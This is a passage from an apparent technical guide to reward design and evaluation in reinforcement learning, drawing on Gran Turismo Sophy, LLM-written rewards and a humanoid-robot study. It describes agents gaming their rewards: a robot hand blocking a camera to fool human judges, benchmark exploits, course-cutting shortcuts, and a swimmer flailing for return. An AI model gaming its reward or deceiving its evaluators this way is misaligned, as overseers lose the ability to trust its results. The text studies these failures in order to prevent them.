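
The agent's best choice is to shove under the first scheme, stay behind under the second, ram under the third and pass cleanly under the fourth. The small penalty ensures that contact always reduces the agent's reward, even when the blame rules have a gap. The large penalty deters serious offences without making every close pass too risky. However, a shove that earned 8 points would still be worthwhile under the fourth scheme.

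The same arithmetic helps explain why a penalty for any contact no longer made Sophy timid. If a clumsy driver touches the other car in half its passes, a pass under the fourth scheme is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 on average, and the driver is better off staying behind. Sophy had become a better driver since the first tests, partly because it had larger networks and better observations. An early version detected opponents with up to two dozen virtual rays, which measured distance but not speed and could miss a car between them. The final version received a list of nearby cars with their positions, velocities and accelerations.

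The opponents an agent trains against also affect how risky a pass seems. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams against the October 2021 version of Sophy. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers' behavior varied too little. Agents that trained against crash-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to contact, so they kept away and were uncompetitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both team score and collisions.

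Racing only against copies of itself would not have prepared Sophy to race people either. A person may brake for a corner slightly earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that does not expect this runs into the back of that person's car. Developers chose the mixture of opponents by hand.

Wurman and colleagues also trained agents with the October set-up but without parts of the collision penalty. These agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the penalties mattered even after Sophy's driving and opponents had improved.

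### The two events of 2021

In each event, four copies of Sophy competed against four of the world's best players in three races. On 2 July, the human team won 86 points to 70. Sophy received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one collision penalty.

Sophy won the rematch 111 days later, on 21 October, by 104 points to 52. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), it took the first two places in every race. But its penalty record had not improved. At Sarthe it again received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. The developers had also enlarged Sophy's network and changed its observations, rewards and training opponents, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards.

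*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) still uses the basic scheme, combining a fixed penalty for any contact with a penalty that grows with the square of the speed difference.

### Hard limits and constraints

A penalty deters bad behaviour only if it outweighs the reward the behaviour earns, whereas a hard limit makes the behaviour impossible. The 2025 racing agent, for example, can change its steering angle by at most 3 degrees per action. The car can still weave left and right in small steps, so the reward also penalises inconsistent steering.

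A *gate* is a milder version, in which a reward counts only while a condition holds. Sophy earns nothing for progress while it is off the course, which reduces the incentive to cut corners. Gates and limits are easy to implement and predictable, but they need a condition that code can check reliably. They can also make exploration harder if an untrained agent rarely meets the condition.

Some behaviour is acceptable only if it is rare. *Constrained reinforcement learning* handles this by separating the reward from a cost, such as the number of collisions, and looking for the policy that maximises

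J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total over an episode and d is the limit. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight λ, and adjusts that weight after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_cost − d))

Suppose the limit is one collision per race, the penalty per collision λ is 2, and the step size η is 0.5. If the agent averages three collisions, λ rises to 3. If it later averages 0.6, λ falls by 0.2. The designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions, and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it.

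However, λ reacts late, so the collision rate can swing above and below the limit during training. The limit also applies to the average, so an occasional race can still be very bad. A constraint also works poorly if it measures the wrong thing. If Sophy's developers had limited the collisions that their rules blamed on the agent, the agent could have used the same loopholes. A limit of zero on all contact would probably have brought back the timid driver.

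### Imitating reference motion

When the agent does the task but moves badly, a recording of good movement may be easier to supply than a penalty for each fault. The simplest version compares the agent's joint angles q with the angles q\* at the same moment in the recording:

r = exp(−k × sum of (q − q\*)²)

With k = 2 and ten joints, the reward is 0.82 if every joint is 0.1 radians off, but only 0.007 if every joint is 0.5 radians off. A strange gait that scores well for speed would therefore lose nearly all of this reward.

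Someone has to provide a recording that suits the agent's body, and an animator's clip may require forces that the agent's joints can't produce. The recording's timing is also fixed, so a robot that stumbles falls behind and loses reward for reaching the right pose half a second late. The adversarial motion priors in ARC Raiders avoid this timing problem by comparing short stretches of movement regardless of when they occur.

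With that method, if the reference clips include a character standing still, the agent may collect the full style reward by standing still, so the task reward must be large enough to make it move. Neither version corrects a faulty task reward, so an agent can still walk naturally in the wrong direction.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't describe in code. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for backflips learns from people's choices between short clips. If its predicted rewards add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, its formula for the probability that a person prefers A simplifies to

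P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

Training reduces the loss −log P(chosen clip). With totals of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so surprising answers change the model most.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons between clips, its prediction of which clip a person will prefer depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. But in a task where episodes can end early, an extra 1 per step rewards the agent for staying alive, and subtracting 1 could make it better to fall over. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine which constant to add. One solution is to train with episodes of fixed length.

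#### Why feedback must continue

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training clips. But the agent searches for whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose the agent chooses among a hundred equally good, unfamiliar behaviours, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model overrates the highest-scoring one by about 2.5. An agent that trains on this reward will therefore tend to find behaviour that the model overrates, even if the model is right on average.

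People therefore need to keep judging new clips throughout training, so that the model learns to score each new exploit lower. Penalizing the agent for visiting unfamiliar states can also limit the harm from these exploits.

The main drawback of learning a reward from human comparisons is the time people spend making them. The reward also keeps changing, so the critic has to relearn its predictions, and SAC must recalculate the rewards for old experience in its buffer. More comparisons don't help if the exploit also fools the human judge, as happened when a robot hand blocked the camera's view of an object.

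### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code, which makes it practical to try many of them. The best-known early system was Eureka (2023). As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. It then gives the model a summary of how each reward term changed during training and asks for better versions.

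Eureka evaluates rewards using a task score that someone must write beforehand. If that score has a loophole, Eureka will favour rewards that exploit it. Later systems replaced the score with other ways of evaluating rewards.

#### Automated reward design for Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) returned to Sophy's problem in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They gave their system a single instruction, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and the system repeats five steps.

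1. *Generate.* OpenAI's GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms. It sees the names and descriptions of the available measurements, but not the game's code.
2. *Filter.* The system calculates how well each function agrees with its earlier judgments of driving, and keeps the best five.
3. *Train.* It trains an agent with each of the five, for a fifth of the time that Sophy normally needs.
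4. *Compare.* GPT-4.1 examines video and driving data from each pair of agents and describes the differences, and a language model then picks the better agent. With five agents there are ten pairs, and the system turns the ten results into a ranking.
5. *Revise.* A person, in these experiments one of the researchers, comments on the best agent. GPT-4o uses the comments and the training record to revise the reward.

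After four rounds, the researchers trained a new agent with the final reward for the full training time. They repeated the whole search ten times. A normal training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, so the 20 short runs in one search would take roughly 40 days if run one after another.

Ma and colleagues tested the agents by starting them last in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. They disqualified an agent if it spent more time in contact with other cars or off the course than the worst of five Sophy agents. They compared the full system with one that wrote a single reward per round and one that replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

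| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose agent placed higher than Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car | 243 metres | 269 metres | 320 metres |

Sophy's average distance was 318 metres, compared with 549 metres for an expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. The full system can therefore match or beat a reward that experts refined over years, but it did not do so reliably. The test also used only one car and one track, and the researchers gave the system carefully prepared descriptions of the measurements at the start.

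The researchers also asked the system for agents that drove in reverse or drifted as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each behavior.

The model that compared agents was a reasonable substitute for a person. Its choices matched those of people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. With video alone, the model's figure fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. But without human comments, good comparisons were not enough to guide the reward towards acceptable driving in seven of ten searches.

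The filter probably contributed little. It predicted which rewards would produce better agents only after about 100 comparisons, and no search collected more than 40.

A reward that looks right still has to be tested by training an agent with it. In a further test, Ma and colleagues took the final rewards from two weak searches and adjusted their weights until both rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one. One of the retrained agents improved, while the other also finished higher in its races but had more collisions.

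Agents could also exploit the final test. Some took illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues had to include time off the course. Time in contact is a crude measure of sportsmanship, since a hard shove lasting a tenth of a second counts less than a gentle touch lasting a full second. It also doesn't show who was to blame, which was Sophy's original problem.

#### Judging from video

Reward Design Agent (RDA) relies more heavily on a model's visual input. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to divide an instruction into smaller tasks, write rewards, and watch the trained robots. The system scores each task, explains what went wrong, and then revises the reward.

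In one example, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a box, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot successfully moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the box. It multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact value for the hand that was touching less, so the robot received no reward for progress unless both hands touched the box.

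GPT-4.1 graded how closely the final behaviour followed the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On four whole-body humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. Eureka's humanoid threw the package to its target. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks the difference was smaller, with RDA averaging 0.95 and Eureka 0.87.

These results support watching the agent as well as counting successes. But a model also graded the outcome, so any fault that both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss on video would remain after the search and still receive a good grade. RDA can also write conflicting rewards. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

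#### Judging from training logs

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let Anthropic's model Claude run most of a project to train a simulated four-legged robot. Over more than 70 experiments, a person chose the broad direction, while Claude edited rewards, started and stopped training runs, and read the logs to decide what to try next.

The total reward was a poor way to compare policies trained with different reward weights, because a larger weight can raise the total even if the robot walks no better. The best policy had a reward of 153.4 and an error of 0.263 in following the commanded speed. When Claude increased the weights on the terms for following commands, the reward rose to 174.1, but the error also rose, to 0.282. The speed error does not depend on the weights, so it was the fair comparison.

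Survival could also be misleading. One type of policy usually lasted until the time limit by standing still. The failure was clear from its speed error, which stayed above 1.4.

Even the speed error depends on the test conditions. The simulator kept freezing on ground with boxes and stairs, so Claude switched to slopes and gentler rough ground. More runs then finished, but a low error on the new terrain doesn't show that the robot can climb stairs. A judge that reads only the logs could easily miss that the task has become easier.

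#### Testing the judges

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six automated methods, including Eureka and RDA, on the same tasks, with similar amounts of training for most of them. Their scores were surprisingly similar. The study also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped. These included giving the language model a summary of the results and keeping the version of each policy that scored best during training, which may not be the last one.

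Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the robots completed the task and moved naturally. On humanoid walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's maximum reward, and all nine looked unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple controllers that earned similar rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking on the spot. The benchmark's own reward was therefore exploitable, regardless of which method was used to write the training reward.

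In an assistive task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. People watching a video can't see how hard a robot is pressing. Their ratings of success correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but they suggest that video is a weak basis for judging tasks that depend on force or exact speed.

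A model that watches video is likely to have the same difficulty. In this study, one such model also scored clips where the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers discovered this only by checking the clips themselves. They recommend giving the model measurements along with the video, and the agreement rates from Gran Turismo support this.

### Which repair to try first

The cheapest repairs are also the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with them.

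1. Look for a cause outside the reward, such as a simulator bug, a missing observation or unsuitable training opponents. Sophy's timidity was partly a problem of this kind, and changing the penalties alone might not have solved it.
2. If code can reliably detect the bad behaviour, use a hard limit or a gate. Then check that an untrained agent can still earn some reward.
3. If code can detect only the obvious cases, combine a small penalty for all cases with a larger one for the obvious ones. Before training, calculate what the agent would earn by doing nothing. If that is more than it would earn by doing the task with some mistakes, the penalties are too large.
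4. If it is easier to name an acceptable rate of bad behaviour than a fair penalty, use a constraint that adjusts the penalty automatically.
5. If the agent completes the task but moves badly, add reference motion.
6. If people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it, train a reward model on their comparisons, and keep collecting comparisons for as long as the agent is learning.

A language model can help draft a reward at any of these stages. A fully automated search is worthwhile mainly when training is fast and the results can be compared reliably. Someone should still watch the selected agents and check measurements not used in the selection.

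## Testing whether the agent learned what you think

A single successful training run is weak evidence that a reward and its settings work. The run may have been lucky, or the measurements may have counted a failure as a success. Repeating the training shows whether the first run was lucky, but a faulty measurement repeats the same error every time, so a designer has to check for each problem separately.

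### Why identical runs differ

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it changes the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and any random events in the environment. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute the variation between runs to agents starting with different weights and then generating different training data. That data can magnify a small initial difference. Irpan, whose pendulum agent failed to learn in three of ten runs, suspects that an agent that happens to find good actions early then trains on better data, while one that doesn't becomes more confident that anything new will fail.

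*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed how misleading an average over a few runs can be. The team trained the simulated HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, so a researcher could also choose a split that exaggerates the gap. Yet five runs was a high number for the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five or fewer.

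In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on published comparisons. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. Some published scores were far above or below the score of a typical sample, and published rankings may have put at least one pair of algorithms in the wrong order. They recommended reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single number.

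### Reading five scores

Suppose five runs with different seeds score 900, 950, 1,000, 300 and 980. The mean is 826 and the median, the middle score, is 950. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s / √n = 826 ± 2.776 × 296 / √5 = 826 ± 368

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. The interval therefore stretches from about 458 to 1,194. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean, provided the scores follow a bell curve.

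These scores don't, since four runs worked and one failed. The upper end of the interval is higher than any run achieved, and the mean describes neither the successes nor the failure. The median describes a typical success, but it would still be 950 if the failed run had scored zero. Agarwal's team favours the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. Dropping one run from each end gives 943, which also doesn't reflect the failure. With so few runs, listing all five scores is clearest.

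A designer can justify excluding a run because, for example, the computer crashed, but not because the agent learned badly. Without the bad run, the other four have a mean of about 958 with an interval of ± 69, which makes the result look better and about five times as precise. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping outliers, and the failed run may be the most useful of the five. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 72%.

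#### How many seeds to use

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated tasks and calculated how the confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, it extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it more slowly, and the researchers settled on ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval still extended about 5% of the mean to either side on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

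On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. If 20% of runs fail, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed, and their close agreement will hide the failure rate. The chance that ten runs will all succeed is only 11%.

Repeating a run with the *same* seed is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't show that the method works with another seed. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover. Five PPO runs with one seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of their mean. Exact repetition is also hard to achieve, because parallel calculations on a graphics processor can vary slightly even when the seed is fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*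 sets a more practical standard, in which the designer records enough to rerun each seed and draws no conclusion that depends on a single seed.

Agents with equal scores can also behave differently. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated sprinters trained from five different seeds all covered between 98 and 101 metres in ten seconds. Their legs moved alike, but their arms did not, and two had a pronounced, uneven arm swing. The upper body contributed less to the reward, which may explain the difference. The arm movement could affect which of the five a studio is willing to use for a game character.

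#### Choosing one policy

A researcher comparing algorithms wants to know how well a method usually works, but a studio or robotics team may need only one good policy, so it can train five and keep the best. The bad runs still matter, because the team will probably have to retrain after a design change.

The highest test score among several saved policies will usually be too optimistic. Suppose ten policies all have a true average score of 800, but each test score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 50. The best of the ten will score about 877 on average. Testing the winner again on new episodes removes this bias. The same problem has distorted research, because some papers reported the highest score at any point in training and others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues applied both rules to one algorithm, its score changed by more than the real difference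 between the algorithms being compared.

### Failures that the logs counted as successes

Using more seeds reduces random error but doesn't correct a measurement that is wrong in the same way every time. Bora's October 2026 study of a simulated humanoid contains several such measurements. The robot is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms, and its policy controls 11 joints in the legs and waist. Bora trained it with PPO in four stages. The robot first learned to stand and walk while its arms moved, then to walk faster, then to cope with rapid arm movements, and finally to follow set leg movements.

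Bora argues that the reward is only one of four proxies in such a project, and all four went wrong. The other three are a test score, which a curriculum uses in place of competence; a statistic, which an evaluation uses in place of robustness; and a reference motion, which takes the place of a skill the robot can actually perform.

#### The reward: creeping and twisting

When the robot's command was to stand still, the speed term of the reward was

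r = exp(−v² / 0.25)

where v is the speed at which the robot drifts, in metres per second. This curve is almost flat near its peak. Drifting at 0.05 metres per second still earns 99% of the full reward, and drifting at 0.2 earns 85%. If stepping forward makes balancing even slightly easier, the gain can exceed this tiny loss. Suppose the gain at low speeds is 0.8v. The total reward then rises from a standstill to a peak at about 0.10 metres per second, so the robot earns more by creeping than by standing still. Bora's robot crept forward every time its command was to stand.

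The remedy is a penalty proportional to speed, which discourages even the slightest drift. Bora subtracted 1.5 times the speed, but only while the robot was supposed to stand. In the example, moving now loses 1.5v and gains 0.8v, so standing still is best. In Bora's simulation, this penalty cut the robot's drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

The second fault involved the waist. Bora had removed a penalty on waist movement for rough ground, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. No other term of the reward mentioned the waist angle, so any slight advantage in turning it one way could push it as far as it would go. The waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step of the test. Meanwhile, the logs improved:

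| | Waist stuck at its limit | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Episodes ending in a fall | 2.8% | 5.3% |

A designer who read only these two lines would have kept the twisted robot. Bora recommends giving every joint that the policy controls a preferred or commanded position and a penalty near its limits. In the final version, the robot received a target angle for its waist and earned reward for matching it. Logging the share of time each joint spent at its limit would also have exposed the fault.

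#### The curriculum: a gate that never refused

A *curriculum gate* is a test that decides whether an agent moves on to a harder task. The robot kept passing Bora's leg-lifting gate, which required an average joint error below 0.25 radians, even though the lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees).

Some algebra shows why. Suppose the gate averages the error over J joints and T time steps. One joint misses by e\* during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The large error occurs ρT times, and there are JT measurements in all, so

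average error ≤ (ρT × e\* + JT × ε) / JT = ρe\* / J + ε

If the gate's threshold is τ, it is certain to pass any failure for which

e\* < J(τ − ε) / ρ

Bora calls this effect *dilution*. The gate tracked ten joints, and the leg was supposed to be raised for about 30% of the motion. With τ = 0.25 and ε = 0.04, the gate passes any miss of less than 7 radians, which is more than a full turn, so no hip error could have stopped the robot from advancing. The hip missed by 1.03 radians, which added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 to the average. Requiring the robot not to fall made no difference, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

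Bora's proposed gate uses the largest error among the joints the motion moves, averaged over several episodes so that one bad moment doesn't decide the result. The hip's error would then count in full, at four times the threshold. The gate also checks directly that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the motion and reaches a minimum height.

The log did contain a clue that the gate was working only as a timer. It could raise the difficulty at most once every 42 updates or so, and it did so seven times at intervals of 41 to 44 updates. Bora therefore recommends counting how often a gate blocks an increase in difficulty and distrusting one that never does. An easy task could produce the same record, so it also makes sense to test the gate on a known failure, such as a robot that just stands there, which a useful gate would block.

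A gate can also be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lifting motion, but the reference motion at half size kept it in the air for only about 30%. The designer can avoid this by playing the reference motion without a policy at each level of difficulty and setting the threshold no higher than the result.

Restarting training can make the logs misleading as well. The restart that lowered the speed limit for Bora's robot also reset the curriculum to easier ground, from level 5.6 to 3.5. After such a restart, a policy may appear to improve only because the test has become easier. Saving the curriculum level with the network prevents the reset, and comparing policies on one fixed set of tests keeps changes in difficulty from affecting the results.

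#### The measurement: false lifts and badly timed pushes

During training, Bora's logs showed the foot reaching 61% to 69% of its target height. With exploration noise switched off, the policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise varied the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, compared with 6 at the hips, and this tipped the foot onto its toe. The middle of the foot rose, so the log recorded a lift, although the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. Averaging over more episodes would only have given a more precise measurement of the noise's effect.

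Bora's remedies are to test the policy without exploration noise and to count height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton. The force condition is useful even during training, because random ankle movements can't easily satisfy it.

A separate test measured how well the robot recovered from being pushed. All the simulated robots started together, walked for a fixed time and then received a push, so they were all pushed at the same point in their stride. If a stride takes 0.8 seconds and the push comes after 2 seconds, for example, every robot is halfway through its third stride. The test therefore measures recovery only from pushes at that point in the stride, however many robots take part.

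The results made no sense, because a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%. The robot also seemed much weaker on one side than the other. Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which was longer than a stride. Stronger pushes now caused more falls, and the difference between left and right disappeared, which supports the explanation that the timing of the pushes caused the earlier results. The table shows the share of robots that fell in the corrected test, with four push directions combined.

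| Speed of push, in metres per second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Falls while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Training had included pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second, and the fall rate rose steeply above that. A window that lasts a whole number of strides is ideal because it weights every part of the stride equally.

The test also summarised its results incorrectly. It reported the strongest push that caused no falls in *any one* direction, which sounds as if it covers every direction, but 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another side. A designer can claim that a robot survives a push from all sides only by using the result for the worst side.

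#### The reference: a pose the robot could not hold

The leg-lifting exercise had a more basic problem than its gate. Bora had written the reference motion by hand, and it kept every joint within its limits. But in the raised position, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its standing foot. A robot holding still on one foot will topple unless its centre of mass is above that foot.

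Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg with the noise switched off. The one-legged motion was impossible for the robot, so the best available policy was to copy it as closely as possible without falling, which meant keeping both feet down. Changing the reward could only change which safe motion came closest.

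The remedy starts with a geometric check that designers can make for each pose before any training. Tilting the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres per degree, so moving it 21 centimetres would take 22 degrees. A tilt of 20 degrees was within the joint's 27-degree limit and left the centre of mass only 2 centimetres off. The check applies only to slow movements, because a running robot passes through poses it could never hold.

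Bora also changed what the policy controls:

target joint position = default position + reference offset + 0.5 × action

If the policy outputs zero, the robot plays the reference motion, so the policy has to learn only the corrections. Without corrections, the repaired motion kept the foot off the ground throughout. A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward had moved the joint only 1 to 3 degrees of the required 20. Bora does not report how reliably a policy trained this way performed the lift.

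#### How far to trust the study

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and all its results come from one simulated robot and one training seed. Bora estimated the robot's mass from solid materials and did not use the intended motors' limits. The percentages may therefore be quite different on another robot or even with another seed. The seven failed changes are weaker evidence than the balance calculation, because some of them might have turned out differently with another seed.

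The dilution bound follows from arithmetic and applies to any gate that averages in this way. Other designers can also check their own projects for the causes of the flat speed reward and the synchronised pushes. The study can't establish how common these faults are, or whether the proposed gates would have produced a robot that lifts its leg.

### An acceptance test

These checks are for a trained policy being considered for hardware trials or playtesting. Their order matters because a fault in an early step makes the later results hard to interpret.

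1. *Fix the conditions.* Before training, write down the test episodes and the score needed to pass, then use them for every policy. The list should contain plenty of variety, including different starting positions, commands and push times. It should also include things that stayed constant in training. An earlier policy of Bora's had trained with its arms fixed, and it fell when one arm was held out to the side. Keep a second list of episodes for the policy that wins.

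2. *Turn off exploration noise.* Use the policy's average or most probable action. If the finished game character will choose its actions at random, test it with that amount of randomness and no more.

3. *Train with several seeds.* Five is a reasonable start, with more if any run fails or if two versions have overlapping scores. Report every run. The same applies to tests on hardware, where *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared policies from several seeds on a physical robot.

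4. *Measure outcomes that the agent was not trained on.* For Bora's robot, these would include the force under the lifted foot, the distance drifted while standing and the time each joint spends at its limit. If the reward is high and these are poor, scoring the intended behaviour under the same reward helps to show whether the reward or the search is at fault.

5. *Report the worst case as well as the average.* If a robot falls in 0%, 0%, 2% and 38% of tests from four directions, the average is a harmless-looking 10%. The number of tests also limits what a perfect result can prove. After 32 tests without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 9%, and it takes about 300 to bring that figure down to 1%. The worst of many conditions may be partly bad luck, so repeat that one with new episodes before trying to fix it.

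6. *Watch video of every seed.* Include the best and worst episodes and a few random ones. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rose like that of an agent learning to swim, and only the video showed that it wasn't swimming.

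## Moving a policy from simulator to robot

A policy can pass every test in simulation and still fail on the robot, because the simulator's errors also affect the tests. This happened to Ace, a table-tennis robot whose strokes Sony AI trained entirely in simulation. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so simulated balls dropped sooner than real ones. Some smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew past the end of the real table.

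A policy can fail this way even when the reward is sound. The designers wanted the ball to land on the table, and the policy learned to do that under the simulator's physics. Training favours whatever works best in the simulator, including actions that work only because of an error in the simulator.

### Where simulators go wrong

Friction is a common source of error. A foot slips when the horizontal force on it exceeds the vertical force multiplied by the friction coefficient. If the simulated floor has a coefficient of 1, a foot that presses down with 300 newtons can push backwards with up to 300 newtons, and a policy rewarded for speed may learn to use most of that grip. On a smooth floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the same foot slips if it pushes backwards with more than 120 newtons, and the robot may fall.

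Simulated motors often perform better than real ones. In the simplest model, a motor delivers exactly the torque the controller requests, but real gears flex and lose torque to friction. Real motors also generate heat in their windings, roughly in proportion to the square of torque, so a crouch that needs twice the torque produces about four times the heat. If the simulator doesn't model temperature and the reward barely penalises torque, the policy may learn a stance that overheats the real motors within minutes.

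Even a small force missing from the simulator can matter. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier industrial arm sometimes stopped with an alarm during fast swings because air resistance on the racket required more torque than the arm had to spare. The force was only about 5.8 newtons at 20 metres per second, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object.

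Delay can make a robot shake. Suppose a policy pushes against a vibrating joint's measured velocity to damp the vibration, but each push arrives 20 milliseconds late. If the joint vibrates 5 times a second, the push is a tenth of a cycle late and still removes energy. At 12.5 times a second, it is a quarter of a cycle late and removes none, and at slightly higher frequencies it makes the vibration grow. Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to turn camera input into movement, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a policy trained without the delay would swing at the wrong place.

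Sensor errors can also cause twitching. A simulator can give the policy the robot's exact speed, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had to estimate the speed of their real Go1 with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of the motion. A policy that responds sharply to tiny changes in exact speed will respond just as sharply to noise in the estimate. Errors in mass are easier to overlook. Leaving a battery or bundle of cables out of the simulated robot changes how fast it tips and how much torque it needs to recover.

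These faults can look alike, so it helps to test the joints without ground contact. An engineer can hang the robot in the air and send the same recorded series of joint commands to the robot and the simulator. If the joints move differently, something other than ground contact is wrong. A constant lag suggests delay, while movements that are too small suggest a poor motor model.

Some failures are easy to miss because the robot stays upright. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) commanded a four-legged Unitree Go2, running a policy trained in simulation, to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second, but it reached about 0.15.

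### Training in many versions of the simulator

The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy across many slightly different simulators. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

average of J(π, p), with p drawn at random from P

Here p is one set of simulator parameters, such as friction, masses and delay. P is the range of parameters the designer allows, and J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with parameters p. In the simplest version, each episode begins with a new random p, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as usual.

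For the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 4,096 simulated robots at once. They drew the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.1, scaled the mass of each body part by 0.8 to 1.3, and shifted the centre of mass by up to 2.5 centimetres. They also added noise to most observations and gave each robot a random push every 10 to 15 seconds.

A wide range covers more real conditions but can make the policy overly cautious. Suppose a robot can walk carefully at 0.6 metres per second wherever the friction coefficient is at least 0.2, or briskly at 1.0 metres per second wherever friction is at least 0.6. Its score is its speed if it stays up and zero if it falls. The table shows the average scores when every coefficient in the range is equally likely.

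| Range of friction in training | Careful walk | Brisk walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

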